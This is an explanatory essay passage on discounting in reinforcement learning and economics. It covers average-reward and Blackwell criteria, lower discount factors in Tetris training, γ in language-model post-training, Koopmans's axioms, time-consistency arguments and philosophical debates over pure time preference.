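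At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.43 for walking and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for staying at 0. The best discounted policy is therefore to stay, although the robot could reach the goal and the undiscounted total cost of staying grows without limit. The robot sets off only if γ is above about 0.916.

If the robot had a 10 per cent chance of shutting down permanently after each step, staying would make sense, because it would have a lower average total cost before the shutdown. Without that risk, the factor of 0.9 makes the robot act as if the risk existed. Georgiev and colleagues prove that this can happen in any problem where the robot can either reach the goal or go round in a loop, for some choice of costs and discount factor. They recommend specifying the true costs and having them stop at the goal, which keeps the total finite without discounting.

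How researchers score a finished agent often shows whether they discount because early rewards matter more or only for mathematical convenience. If early rewards mattered more, the score should be discounted too. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers typically report the agent's average total reward over several runs, without discounting and with a fixed limit on the length of each run.

### Average reward

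If a task never ends, the designer can avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step:

g = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[x₀ + x₁ + … + x_T₋₁].

The averages for the three paths are 2, 10 and 11, so the third is best. This criterion is the same as an animal's long-run rate of food intake, except that it averages over equal steps instead of seconds.

Rewards collected only a finite number of times don't change the long-run average. A policy that collects 1,000 units once and then earns 11 per step has the same average as one that earns 11 per step from the start. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by comparing the extra reward at the start, which is called bias optimality.

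The problem is worse in tasks that end. Once the agent finishes, it earns nothing more, so its average reward is zero whatever it did before. To fix this, Dewanto and Gallagher model the task as restarting each time it ends, but this can change the best policy. If Georgiev's robot returns to 0 after reaching the goal, and the return takes one step, it loses 15 over each six-step round trip, or 2.5 per step. It loses only 1 per step by pushing against the wall. The designer would have to add a bonus of more than 9 for reaching the goal to make walking there the better policy.

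### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell (1962) proposed looking for a policy that is best from every state whenever the discount factor γ is at or above some threshold below 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. In the three-path example, the third path is Blackwell optimal and the threshold is 10/11.

Such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. It also maximises average reward, but it doesn't ignore early rewards. Suppose an agent can receive either 2 now, or 1 now and 1 in the next period, after which the task ends. Both policies have an average reward of zero and a total reward of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so only the first is Blackwell optimal. The criterion therefore breaks ties in favour of earlier rewards.

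Dewanto and Gallagher report that the threshold is hard to determine even with full knowledge of the environment, and that it differs between environments of the same type. In their experiment with a small navigation task, it was about 0.83. Lower factors led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed learning. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a task in which the agent makes the wrong choice if γ is below 0.803, and cites a result by Schwartz that no fixed factor below 1 is high enough for every task. Likewise, the switching point in the three-path example would be 0.999 if the third path's reward of 11 started 100 steps after the second path's reward of 10.

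With infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell optimal policy. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can claim a single reward at any step k. The reward is (k − 1)/k, so waiting always increases it slightly. An agent with no deadline and no discounting therefore waits for ever and receives nothing, like the clinic that keeps saving its budget and never treats anyone. With discounting, the agent claims the reward at a step that depends on γ. At γ = 0.9 it should claim the reward at step 4 and get 0.75, and at γ = 0.999 it should wait until step 32 and get 0.97. As γ approaches 1, the best step gets later without limit, so no single policy is best for every γ near 1.

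Hutter argues that a designer who uses discounting still chooses a horizon, because the discount factor implies one. At γ = 0.95, half the total weight falls within about 14 steps. Hutter's alternative gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). Half of the remaining weight then always falls within the next k steps, so an agent at step 10 looks about 10 steps ahead and an agent at step 100 looks about 100. The agent still keeps to its plans because each weight belongs to a fixed step.

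### Averaging over the states a policy visits

An agent's discounted value depends on the state it starts from. If the designer averages that value over the states a policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them in the long run, γ no longer affects which policy is best.

Suppose a machine runs day and night. Its controller cannot detect whether it is day or night, so it has to use one setting throughout. Setting A earns 3 each day and nothing at night, while setting B earns 1.55 each day and each night.

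| | Discounted value from a day, γ = 0.9 | Discounted value from a night, γ = 0.9 | Average of the two | Average reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 15.79 | 14.21 | 15.00 | 1.50 |
| Setting B | 15.50 | 15.50 | 15.50 | 1.55 |

In each row, the average discounted value is ten times the average reward, and 10 is 1/(1 − γ). To see why this always holds, let v(s) be the discounted value of following the policy from state s, and r(s) the expected reward there. Then

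v(s) = r(s) + γ × expected v(next state).

Let X be the average of v(s) over the states, weighted by the share of time the policy spends in each. The average of r(s) with the same weights is the average reward, g. These shares stay the same from one step to the next, so the average value of the next state is also X. The equation becomes X = g + γX, and therefore

X = g/(1 − γ).

Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest value at every γ. In the three-path example, the agent passes through the early states only once, so they do not affect the long-run average. The three paths then have values of 2/(1 − γ), 10/(1 − γ) and 11/(1 − γ), and the third is best even at γ = 0.2.

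In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) use this identity to argue against discounting in tasks that never end. Under the usual definition, the best policy has the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. Large problems have too many states for that, so agents use approximations that treat many states alike, as the controller does, and there may then be no best policy. At γ = 0.9, for example, setting A is better if the controller starts by day, and setting B is better if it starts at night.

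To rank the two settings, the designer must decide how much weight to give each state. Naik and colleagues object to giving all the weight to the starting state, because an agent that runs forever may never return to it. If the designer instead weights each state by how often the agent visits it, the identity applies and the objective is average reward. γ is then a tuning parameter of the algorithm and no longer part of the goal.

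Common methods such as Q-learning can still fail to maximise average reward for some values of γ, because they pick the action with the highest discounted value from the current state. Naik and colleagues give an example with a single choice between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes return to the start after five steps, the second gives twice the average reward per step. An agent that compares discounted values takes the first unless 2γ⁴ is more than 1, which requires γ above 0.841.

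The argument depends on discounting being artificial. If the machine had a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good after each period, its owner should care where it starts, because its life would probably be short. A machine first switched on in the morning should use setting A. Naik and colleagues' case is strongest for the tasks they have in mind, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, where the agent runs indefinitely and the starting state soon stops mattering.

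### When a low factor gives better results

A discount factor well below the designer's true one can improve the agent's performance even by the designer's own standard. Petrik and Scherrer tested this on Tetris in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008). A line counts the same whenever the player clears it, so the natural discount factor is 1. They trained players with different factors and scored each factor by the undiscounted number of lines cleared, averaged over 100 games and ten training runs.

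Players trained with discount factors between 0.84 and 0.88 cleared slightly more than 20,000 lines a game. Those trained with a factor of 1 cleared about 4,000, and the best earlier results with similar methods were about 6,000.

Petrik and Scherrer divide the possible loss into two parts. Training with a lower factor, β, instead of the true factor, γ, makes the agent solve a slightly different problem, which costs at most

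r_max(γ − β)/((1 − β)(1 − γ)).

The agent also solves that problem only approximately, and its errors accumulate over the horizon. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting loss is at most 2βεr_max/(1 − β)³, where ε measures the error of a single step. The first limit rises as β falls, but the second can fall much faster. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and r_max = 10, the combined limit is 180 at β = 0.9 and about 69 at β = 0.77.

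Petrik and Scherrer show that these worst-case limits can be far above the true loss, so the limits do not fully explain the result. Their second explanation is that Tetris players receive rewards only occasionally but make approximation errors constantly. Lowering the factor then reduces the accumulated errors by more than it distorts the values. This would not help in every task, and an agent that could calculate the values exactly would have no reason to use a lower factor.

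### Recent work on average reward

Research on average reward has advanced but remains less complete than the theory of discounting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant progress on efficient algorithms with performance guarantees, but says that many fundamental statistical questions remain open. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) develops such guarantees for one family of algorithms and argues that results for discounted problems can fail when applied to average-reward problems.

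One obstacle, noted in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), is that the Bellman update for evaluating a policy by its average reward is not a contraction in any norm, meaning any standard measure of size. If an estimate is 5 too high in every state, it is still 5 too high after the update.

An error that is the same in every state doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, because it changes the value of every action equally. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, therefore measure the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which excludes any error common to all states. They prove that this gap also shrinks geometrically under average reward, if there is a single best policy and it leads to the same group of recurring states from every start. So guaranteeing fast convergence does not always require γ below 1.

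Another method, reward centring, keeps the discount factor but subtracts the average reward from each reward before discounting. With setting A and γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 150.75 from a day and 149.25 from a night, so the agent has to learn two large numbers accurately to detect a difference of 1.5. Subtracting the average of 1.5 from every reward reduces these values to 0.75 and −0.75. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses reward centring but finds that performance still declines in some tasks when γ is large.

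### How designers set γ in practice

Much current work still treats γ as a number to tune. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on three tasks in small grid worlds. The best effective horizons were 16 and 32 steps (γ = 0.94 and 0.97) for collecting scattered rewards, between 32 and 512 steps for reaching a distant goal, and 128 steps for searching four rooms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts another algorithm's settings while that algorithm runs. The default γ of 0.99 gave the most effective learning with one form of reward. Larger values covered a longer horizon but made learning less stable.

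Developers of large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually do not discount rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. A response has a limited length, so its total reward is finite without discounting. In many set-ups, the model receives a single reward at the end of the response, for example for a correct answer.

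A lower factor would make the model favour short responses. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is discounted to 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. The model would therefore score higher by giving 500-token answers that were right 65 per cent of the time than 1,000-token answers that were always right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes γ as determining a preference for concise responses. The survey suggests that developers could use γ to control length, but says this remains largely unexplored. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) is more sceptical about starting with a low factor and raising it towards 1 during training, because the low factor would weaken the reward for the correct answers that training is meant to produce.

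One experiment suggests that discounting affects more than length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used separate discount factors for different parts of the reward while training a model to reason step by step. A low factor worked well for a penalty on repetition because it tied the penalty to the repeated words. When the researchers lowered the factor on the reward for correct answers, the model abandoned approaches sooner if they did not lead straight to an answer.

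### Behaving impatiently without being impatient

A discount factor chosen for convenience is not evidence that anyone cares less about later rewards. Petrik and Scherrer wanted their Tetris players to clear as many lines as possible, whether early or late, and a factor of about 0.86 helped them do that. If values had been estimated more accurately, the best factor might have been higher, but the aim would have been the same.

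An agent trained this way may still act like an impatient one. With γ = 0.9, it takes the second of the three paths and gives up a unit of reward per step forever. The need for a finite total does not justify that choice, because a discount factor of 0.95 and the average reward also give finite numbers, and both favour the third path. If the designer would raise γ on learning this, 0.9 was only a setting. Keeping 0.9 requires another reason, such as a chance that the agent will shut down, or a real preference for earlier rewards, which some theorists derive from axioms about rational choice.

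## Discounting as a preference in its own right

An agent has a pure time preference if it chooses ten pleasant minutes today over eleven tomorrow, even though it is certain to survive the night and does not need discounting to keep an infinite sum of rewards finite. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, notes that interest, growing wealth and uncertainty can each justify wanting money sooner. None of them can justify this preference, so it would need a different justification.

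### Koopmans's axioms

Some economists start from conditions on a person's choices and work out which formula fits them. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, applied this method to endless consumption plans and showed that a few simple conditions imply impatience for broad classes of plans. He assumed only that the person can rank whole plans, without starting from a utility number for each period (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*).

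His analysis had technical problems, including an unintended implication that utility is bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired it with these conditions:

- Ordering: the person can compare any two plans, and her rankings do not go round in circles.
- Sensitivity: what she consumes in the first period sometimes matters.
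- Continuity: a tiny change in consumption does not make her ranking jump. This condition covers plans that become constant after some date.
- Separability: how she trades today's consumption against tomorrow's does not depend on what comes later.
- Stationarity: if two plans begin with the same consumption, she ranks them the same way after dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier.
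- Constant equivalence: every plan is exactly as good as some plan that never changes.
- Tail robustness: what happens in the sufficiently remote future hardly affects her ranking.

A person meets all of these conditions if and only if she ranks plans by a discounted sum with a constant factor strictly between 0 and 1.

Separability and stationarity together make the factor constant. Stationarity extends the independence of the first two periods to later ones, so the value of a plan is a sum with one term for each period:

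v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …

Adding the same breakfast before every plan moves each outcome one period later, so the person now ranks the plans by v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + …. Stationarity requires the same ranking as before. Two such sums rank all plans alike only if each term in one is the same positive multiple of the matching term in the other, apart from added constants. If that multiple is γ, then v₂ = γv₁, v₃ = γv₂, and so on, which gives the weights 1, γ, γ², ….

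Suppose someone weights utility in three successive periods by 1, 0.9 and 0.85. She prefers 9.2 units of utility in the first period to 10 in the second, because 10 × 0.9 is only 9. If both options come one period later, after an identical first period, they are worth 8.28 and 8.5, so she now prefers the 10. If the third weight were 0.81, the later option would be worth 8.1 and she would still prefer the 9.2.

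### Why an endless future requires impatience

Nothing in that derivation puts γ below 1. Continuity does so, once the plans have no end.

One plan gives 1 unit of utility in the first period and nothing afterwards, and another gives a small amount e in every period forever. At γ = 0.9, the steady plan is worth 10e, so the two tie at e = 0.1. A person who weights all periods equally prefers the steady plan for any positive e, because its total eventually exceeds 1. At e = 0, the steady plan gives her nothing, so she prefers the single unit. This jump in her ranking at zero violates continuity. If the plans lasted only 20 periods, equal weights would cause no jump, because the plans would tie at e = 0.05.

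Koopmans would have liked to treat generations equally. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he reports that no utility function over all infinite consumption paths is both neutral about timing and consistent with other reasonable conditions. According to the discussion in the same volume, this difficulty arises only when the horizon is infinite. His result therefore shows what a complete, continuous ranking of infinite plans requires, and it gives an agent with a finite life no reason to be impatient.

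Unlike interest, the axioms can explain discounting of things that nobody can deposit. Bleichrodt and colleagues' theorem still works if consumption in each period is a state of health. Their conditions can still involve a growth rate. If utility is linear and the person has to rank plans that grow by 10 per cent a period, her discount factor must be below 1/1.1 to keep every plan's total discounted utility finite. An interest rate of 10 per cent would make the factor equal to 1/1.1, which here is only an upper limit.

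Stationarity is also a strong demand. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, an undated philosophy paper, describes someone who would rather eat fish, then vegetables, then fish over three days than vegetables, then fish, then vegetables. If both menus follow a day of fish, she may prefer the second, because she does not want fish twice in a row. Stationarity forbids this switch, although wanting variety does not seem irrational.

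### Plans that an agent later abandons

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz gave a different argument for a constant discount factor. He asked when a person who keeps reconsidering her plan will go on following it.

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which weights a payment t days away by 1/(1 + t), abandons plans if it has to spend each payment on arrival. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31, it plans to wait for the 110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. Thirty days later, the 110 is still a day away and worth only 55 to it, so it takes the 100. With a constant discount factor γ, the agent would compare 100 with 110γ on both days, so it would keep to its plan.

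To prove this in general, let d(t) be the weight a person puts on a payoff t periods away, and suppose she uses the same weights at every date. Today, she values a payoff at date t + 1 at d(t + 1)/d(t) times an equal payoff at date t. When date t arrives, that ratio is d(1)/d(0). She will stick to her plans in every possible choice only if the two ratios are equal for all t, so each weight must be the same multiple of the one before.

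Changing plans can leave an agent worse off. Ahmed gives the example of Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she counts a unit on Thursday as 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she counts it as only 0.2. On Monday someone offers her 30 more units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units, and she accepts because 30 × 0.8 is 24. She now has 40 and 90. On Tuesday she gives up 40 of the Thursday units for 10 on Wednesday, because 40 × 0.2 is only 8. She ends with 50 and 50, which is worse on both days than the 60 and 60 she started with.

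She makes both trades even if she knows about them in advance. If she turned down Monday's offer, she would still accept Tuesday's and end with 70 and 20. On Monday, she values that outcome at 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, which is less than the 90 she assigns to the 50 and 50 she gets by making both trades.

### Consistency without a factor below 1

Strotz assumed that the weights depend only on how far away a payoff is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the agent use a new list of weights at every step. They prove that the agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a rescaling of the first one over the steps that remain. Rescaling keeps plans consistent because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks them. If a later list is not a rescaling, the relative weight of some two steps has changed,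 and the agent will change its mind about some choice between rewards at those steps.

| Way of weighting | Weights on steps 1 to 4, seen from step 1 | Weights on steps 2 to 4, seen from step 2 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | Yes |
| No discounting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| Fixed end after step 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
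| Always two steps, including the current one | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | No |

The agent with a fixed end date and the agent that always looks two steps ahead have the same weights at step 2, but only the two-step agent gave step 3 no weight at step 1. So consistency does not require discounting, and even a constant factor above 1 is consistent in a task that ends.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the two-step agent never collects a reward. The agent can collect only once, at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 the agent plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. At step 2 it sees that it could get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again, and it does the same at every later step. As in Hutter's earlier example of a growing reward, an agent with a constant discount factor below 1 does eventually collect, while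 an undiscounted agent has no best plan.

Small departures from consistency do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper bound on the loss, and this bound shrinks as the differences between successive lists of weights shrink, so rounding errors in a constant factor cannot turn a sensible agent into one that waits forever. They also note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, as the two-step agent does, and that this rarely seems to cause problems.

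An inconsistent agent might be able to repair itself. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that their agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) could switch to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change. If it switches on Monday, then on Tuesday it values an immediate 16 at 16/2 = 8 and 30 a day later at 30/3 = 10. These are the values it gave them on Monday, so it waits as planned. In Lattimore and Hutter's terms, the repaired agent keeps its original list of weights.

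Miller and Yampolskiy deny that an agent without this repair is irrational. Economists usually call an agent rational if it has complete and transitive preferences and acts on them, and an agent can do this at each moment even if its preferences differ from one day to the next. They compare its successive selves to different people, who can disagree without being irrational. But different people can still make costly bargains with each other, as Alice's selves do, and she pays on both days.

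### A factor that changes with the situation

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what a rational agent's preferences look like if its future is uncertain and depends on its own actions. The agent ranks "prospects", each made up of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Pitis imposes seven axioms:

1. Asymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
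2. Negative transitivity: if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good if they lead to the same course of events from the starting state.
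6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks later plans the same way just before it acts and just after.
7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

The first four axioms give each prospect a utility, on a scale that is unique except for its zero point and its unit. By dynamic consistency, the utilities before and after an action rank later plans alike, so one scale must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

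utility now = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected utility from the next state.

The constant R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the multiple Γ is the discount factor for that state and action. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action. It can exceed 1 for a while, because horizon continuity requires only that rewards be discounted in the long run. For example, if the factor is 1.2 for the first step and 0.8 for each step after, a payoff of 10 counts as 12 if it is one step away, 9.6 if two steps away and 7.68 if three.

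Pitis illustrates the need for this with a walk along a cliff. An agent can walk forever on a low, middle or high path, which have utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and it can jump down but not climb up. Pitis also assigns utilities to plans that involve jumping. If a designer uses a fixed factor of 0.9 and chooses rewards that fit the best plans, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path has a value of −20, which is the wrong order. No other fixed factor below 1 solves the problem.

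A fixed factor can still reproduce the agent's best behaviour. For any γ in [0, 1), Pitis shows how to choose rewards that keep the agent's best policy and its utility the same. If the best plan is worth 10 now and 10 at the next step, a designer can use γ = 0.9 with a reward of 1 or γ = 0.5 with a reward of 5. An observer who sees only the agent's best behaviour and does not know the rewards therefore cannot tell which factor the agent has.

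Earlier theorists had derived a similar formula but with a factor of at most 1. One of them, Epstein (1983), extended Koopmans's conditions to choices under risk. The earlier theorists argue that if an agent repeats an action with a factor above 1 more and more times before something good happens, the value grows without limit, which contradicts their assumption that utility is bounded. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot move a pawn to the same square three times running, and that an agent need not have preferences about impossible histories.

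Pitis's factor, Γ, can describe an agent that cares more about the next step in some situations than in others, whether or not it can save anything. An interest rate, by contrast, gives the same factor to everyone who can trade at it. But Pitis's axioms do not explain why Γ has the value it has, and an agent that does not discount satisfies all seven axioms in any task that ends.

### Whether time alone is a reason

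The founders of the standard model did not regard it as a guide to how people should value the future. In 1928 Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Samuelson wrote in 1937 that the idea of his analysis influencing ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes both and argues that economists began to treat a constant discount rate as the rational one only after Strotz's result.

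Ramsey's view belongs to a long tradition of temporal neutrality, which holds that the date of a benefit does not matter in itself. The philosopher John Rawls, following Henry Sidgwick, allowed that a person may give a nearer benefit more weight because it is more certain, and may allow for changes in what she can enjoy. But he held that she should not prefer a smaller good to a larger one only because it comes sooner. This position is strong because it can accommodate nearly every reason people give for discounting. Once risk, growth and changing tastes are counted separately, it is hard to say what the date adds. Neutralists can also explain why people discount anyway. Plato, as Ahmed recounts, thought that people confuse what is far away with what is small.

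Compounding makes the effect of a pure time preference easier to see. At 5 per cent a year, sparing one person an hour of pain today counts as much as sparing 131 people the same pain a century from now. If the weights kept rising at the same rate into the past, an hour of one person's pain 400 years ago would count as much as an hour for each of 300 million people today. Lenders' acceptance of 5 per cent does not show that people discount pain at that rate, because a patient lender who expects to be richer would also accept it. A better defence is that each person discounts from her own present and has no reason to rank the past at all. This answers the objection about past pain, but not the one about pain a century from now.

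Other philosophers, and most economists, think that a preference needs no justification. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. Economists commonly hold the milder view that preferences can be criticised only when they conflict with one another. On this view, an agent that takes ten pleasant minutes over eleven, and sticks to its plans, makes no mistake. A neutralist will object that the agent ends up with less pleasure. The reply is that the agent never wanted the largest total, and that the neutralist needs a premise beyond consistency to show that it should have.

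### From neutrality to a constant rate

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to derive a constant discount rate from a weaker kind of neutrality. It begins with a gap in Strotz's argument. Someone who prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, violates stationarity. She has not yet reversed any choice, because she holds both preferences on the same day. If she still prefers to wait when day 30 arrives, nobody can exploit her.

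The missing condition is invariance, meaning that she answers "100 today or 110 tomorrow?" the same way whatever day she is asked. Any two of stationarity, invariance and time consistency imply the third, a result the paper credits to Halevy (2015). The woman who sticks to her plan on day 30 is consistent but violates invariance, since she has become more patient. Experiments by Halevy and by Janssens and colleagues (2017) found that a substantial number of people violate invariance, so not everyone who violates stationarity will change her plans.

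The new argument derives stationarity from two conditions, consistency and invariance. If it should not matter which moment is the present, a person's ranking of two dated payoffs should not change as time passes (consistency). If the calendar date should not matter either, she should treat the same delays alike in any year (invariance). Stationarity then implies a constant discount rate, given the usual axioms of expected utility.

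Calendar dates often matter. Strotz's own example was champagne, which is worth more on a birthday than the day after. The paper favours a reply by Steele (2021), who would treat birthday champagne as a different good with its own utility and apply invariance only to what is left. A harder objection is that people's tastes change. Someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream and now prefers coffee has violated consistency without being irrational, so the argument may apply only while her tastes are stable.

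Even if both claims hold, they are weaker than what Ramsey and Rawls had in mind. A person who halves the weight of her enjoyment with each year of delay satisfies both, because she does so at every moment and in every year. The paper acknowledges that its argument leaves the rate open, so it could be high, zero or negative. It then considers a stricter principle, that delays never matter, which would make the rate zero. Under this principle, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would have to prefer it even if the blue car came today and the red one in a hundred years. The paper suggests that anyone who wants to require a zero rate probably has to give up the view that single preferences are beyond criticism.

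### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit offered a reason for discounting that does not treat the date as important in itself. He thought it is reasonable for a person to care specially about her own future partly because she has psychological connections to her later self, such as memories, beliefs, intentions and lasting character traits. Fewer of these connections hold over longer periods, so she may reasonably care less about herself in thirty years than about herself next week. This could justify giving less weight to a pleasant afternoon in old age, which interest on savings could not justify.

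Ahmed objects that the argument supports the wrong kind of discounting. Suppose half of Alice's concern for her future rests on memories, which disappear at 50 per cent a day, and half on character traits, which disappear at 20 per cent a day. These rates are unrealistically fast to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | Weight on well-being | Share of the previous day's weight |
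|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.319 | 0.72 |

The weight falls more slowly as time goes on, because most of the connections that remain are durable. Alice's discount factor is therefore not constant. If she discounts in the same way every day, someone can exploit her as before, though she loses less. If she again starts with 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday, then on Monday she will give up 14.2 of Wednesday's units for 20 more on Thursday. On Tuesday she will give up 20.2 of Thursday's units for 14 more on Wednesday, which leaves her with 59.8 on each day.

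Parfit also thought that continuity matters. Two stages of a life are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages links them, even if few direct connections remain. Ahmed considers giving continuity a fixed share of Alice's concern, but this acts like a connection that never fades and makes the same problem worse. She could instead weight later well-being by her confidence that she will still be continuous with the person who gets it. That can produce a constant discount factor, but it discounts only for the risk of not surviving, so it gives her no reason to discount well-being she is certain to receive.

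A defender of Parfit could let Alice become more patient as she gets older, so that her relative weights on any two dates never change. Miller and Yampolskiy's repaired agent does this, and nobody can exploit it. Ahmed replies that Alice's concern for the next ten days would then depend on how long she has already lived, even if her connections to those days had not changed. Another defence is that real people do not know how fast their various connections fade. Ahmed answers that Parfit's argument is about how people ought to care, so it should also apply to someone who does know.

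Parfit's idea partly survives the objection, which would not apply if all the connections faded at one rate. The objection shows that someone whose concern follows the connections exactly may make bad trades, but fading connections could still be a reason for less concern. Whether that makes her irrational is also open to dispute. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* asks whether a person should worry about a small inconsistency if she has good reason to think that nobody is waiting to profit from it.

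### Limited capacity to appreciate the future

A person may also discount because caring about a distant pleasure takes effort. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller. *Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2026) turns this idea into a model in which the agent chooses its own discount factors. Unlike Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster, this agent knows how good the later outcome will be but finds it hard to care about it.

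For a plan that gives utility u(xₜ) in period t, the agent picks factors D(t) between 0 and 1 to maximise

the sum over future periods of D(t)u(xₜ) − φₜ(D(t)),

where φₜ(D(t)) is the mental cost of raising the factor to D(t). The total cost cannot exceed a capacity K. The agent then uses the chosen factors to value the plan. Larger rewards justify more effort, which explains why people tend to be more patient about large sums than small ones. Once the agent reaches its capacity, it can become more patient about one period only by becoming less patient about another.

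Noor and Takeoka give the example of someone who prefers 300 dollars in two periods to 100 now, but prefers the plan with 100 now if both plans also include 200 next period. Suppose utility equals dollars and each discount factor uses up 100 times its square from her total capacity of 25. The squares of the factors can then add up to at most 0.25, and she uses her full capacity for each plan with a later reward.

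| Plan | Factor for next period | Factor for the period after | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now | – | – | 100 |
| 300 in two periods | – | 0.50 | 150 |
| 100 now and 200 next period | 0.50 | – | 200 |
| 200 next period and 300 in two periods | 0.28 | 0.42 | 180 |

Adding the same 200 to both plans reverses her choice, because she has to divide her effort between two later rewards in one plan but not the other. This violates the separability that the discounted sum requires. A constant interest rate cannot produce the reversal, since the present value of 300 dollars received two periods from now does not depend on what else arrives in the meantime.

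The model also predicts that people can become more patient as they age, because they have fewer future periods to think about. But greater capacity does not always increase saving. A person who foresees her own inconsistency may save less when all her later selves gain capacity too, because the gain can worsen the conflict between them.

Noor and Takeoka cite experiments by Deck and Jahedi in which people became more impatient while doing a mentally demanding task, and work by Hershfield and colleagues in which people saved more after seeing images of their future selves. These results fit the model but do not show that people choose discount factors by weighing costs against benefits. They do make it harder to treat a person's measured impatience as a fixed taste. If she would wait for the 300 dollars when rested but not when distracted, a neutralist can say that distraction led her into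 a mistake. Someone who thinks preferences need no defence has to decide which of her two choices expresses her preference.
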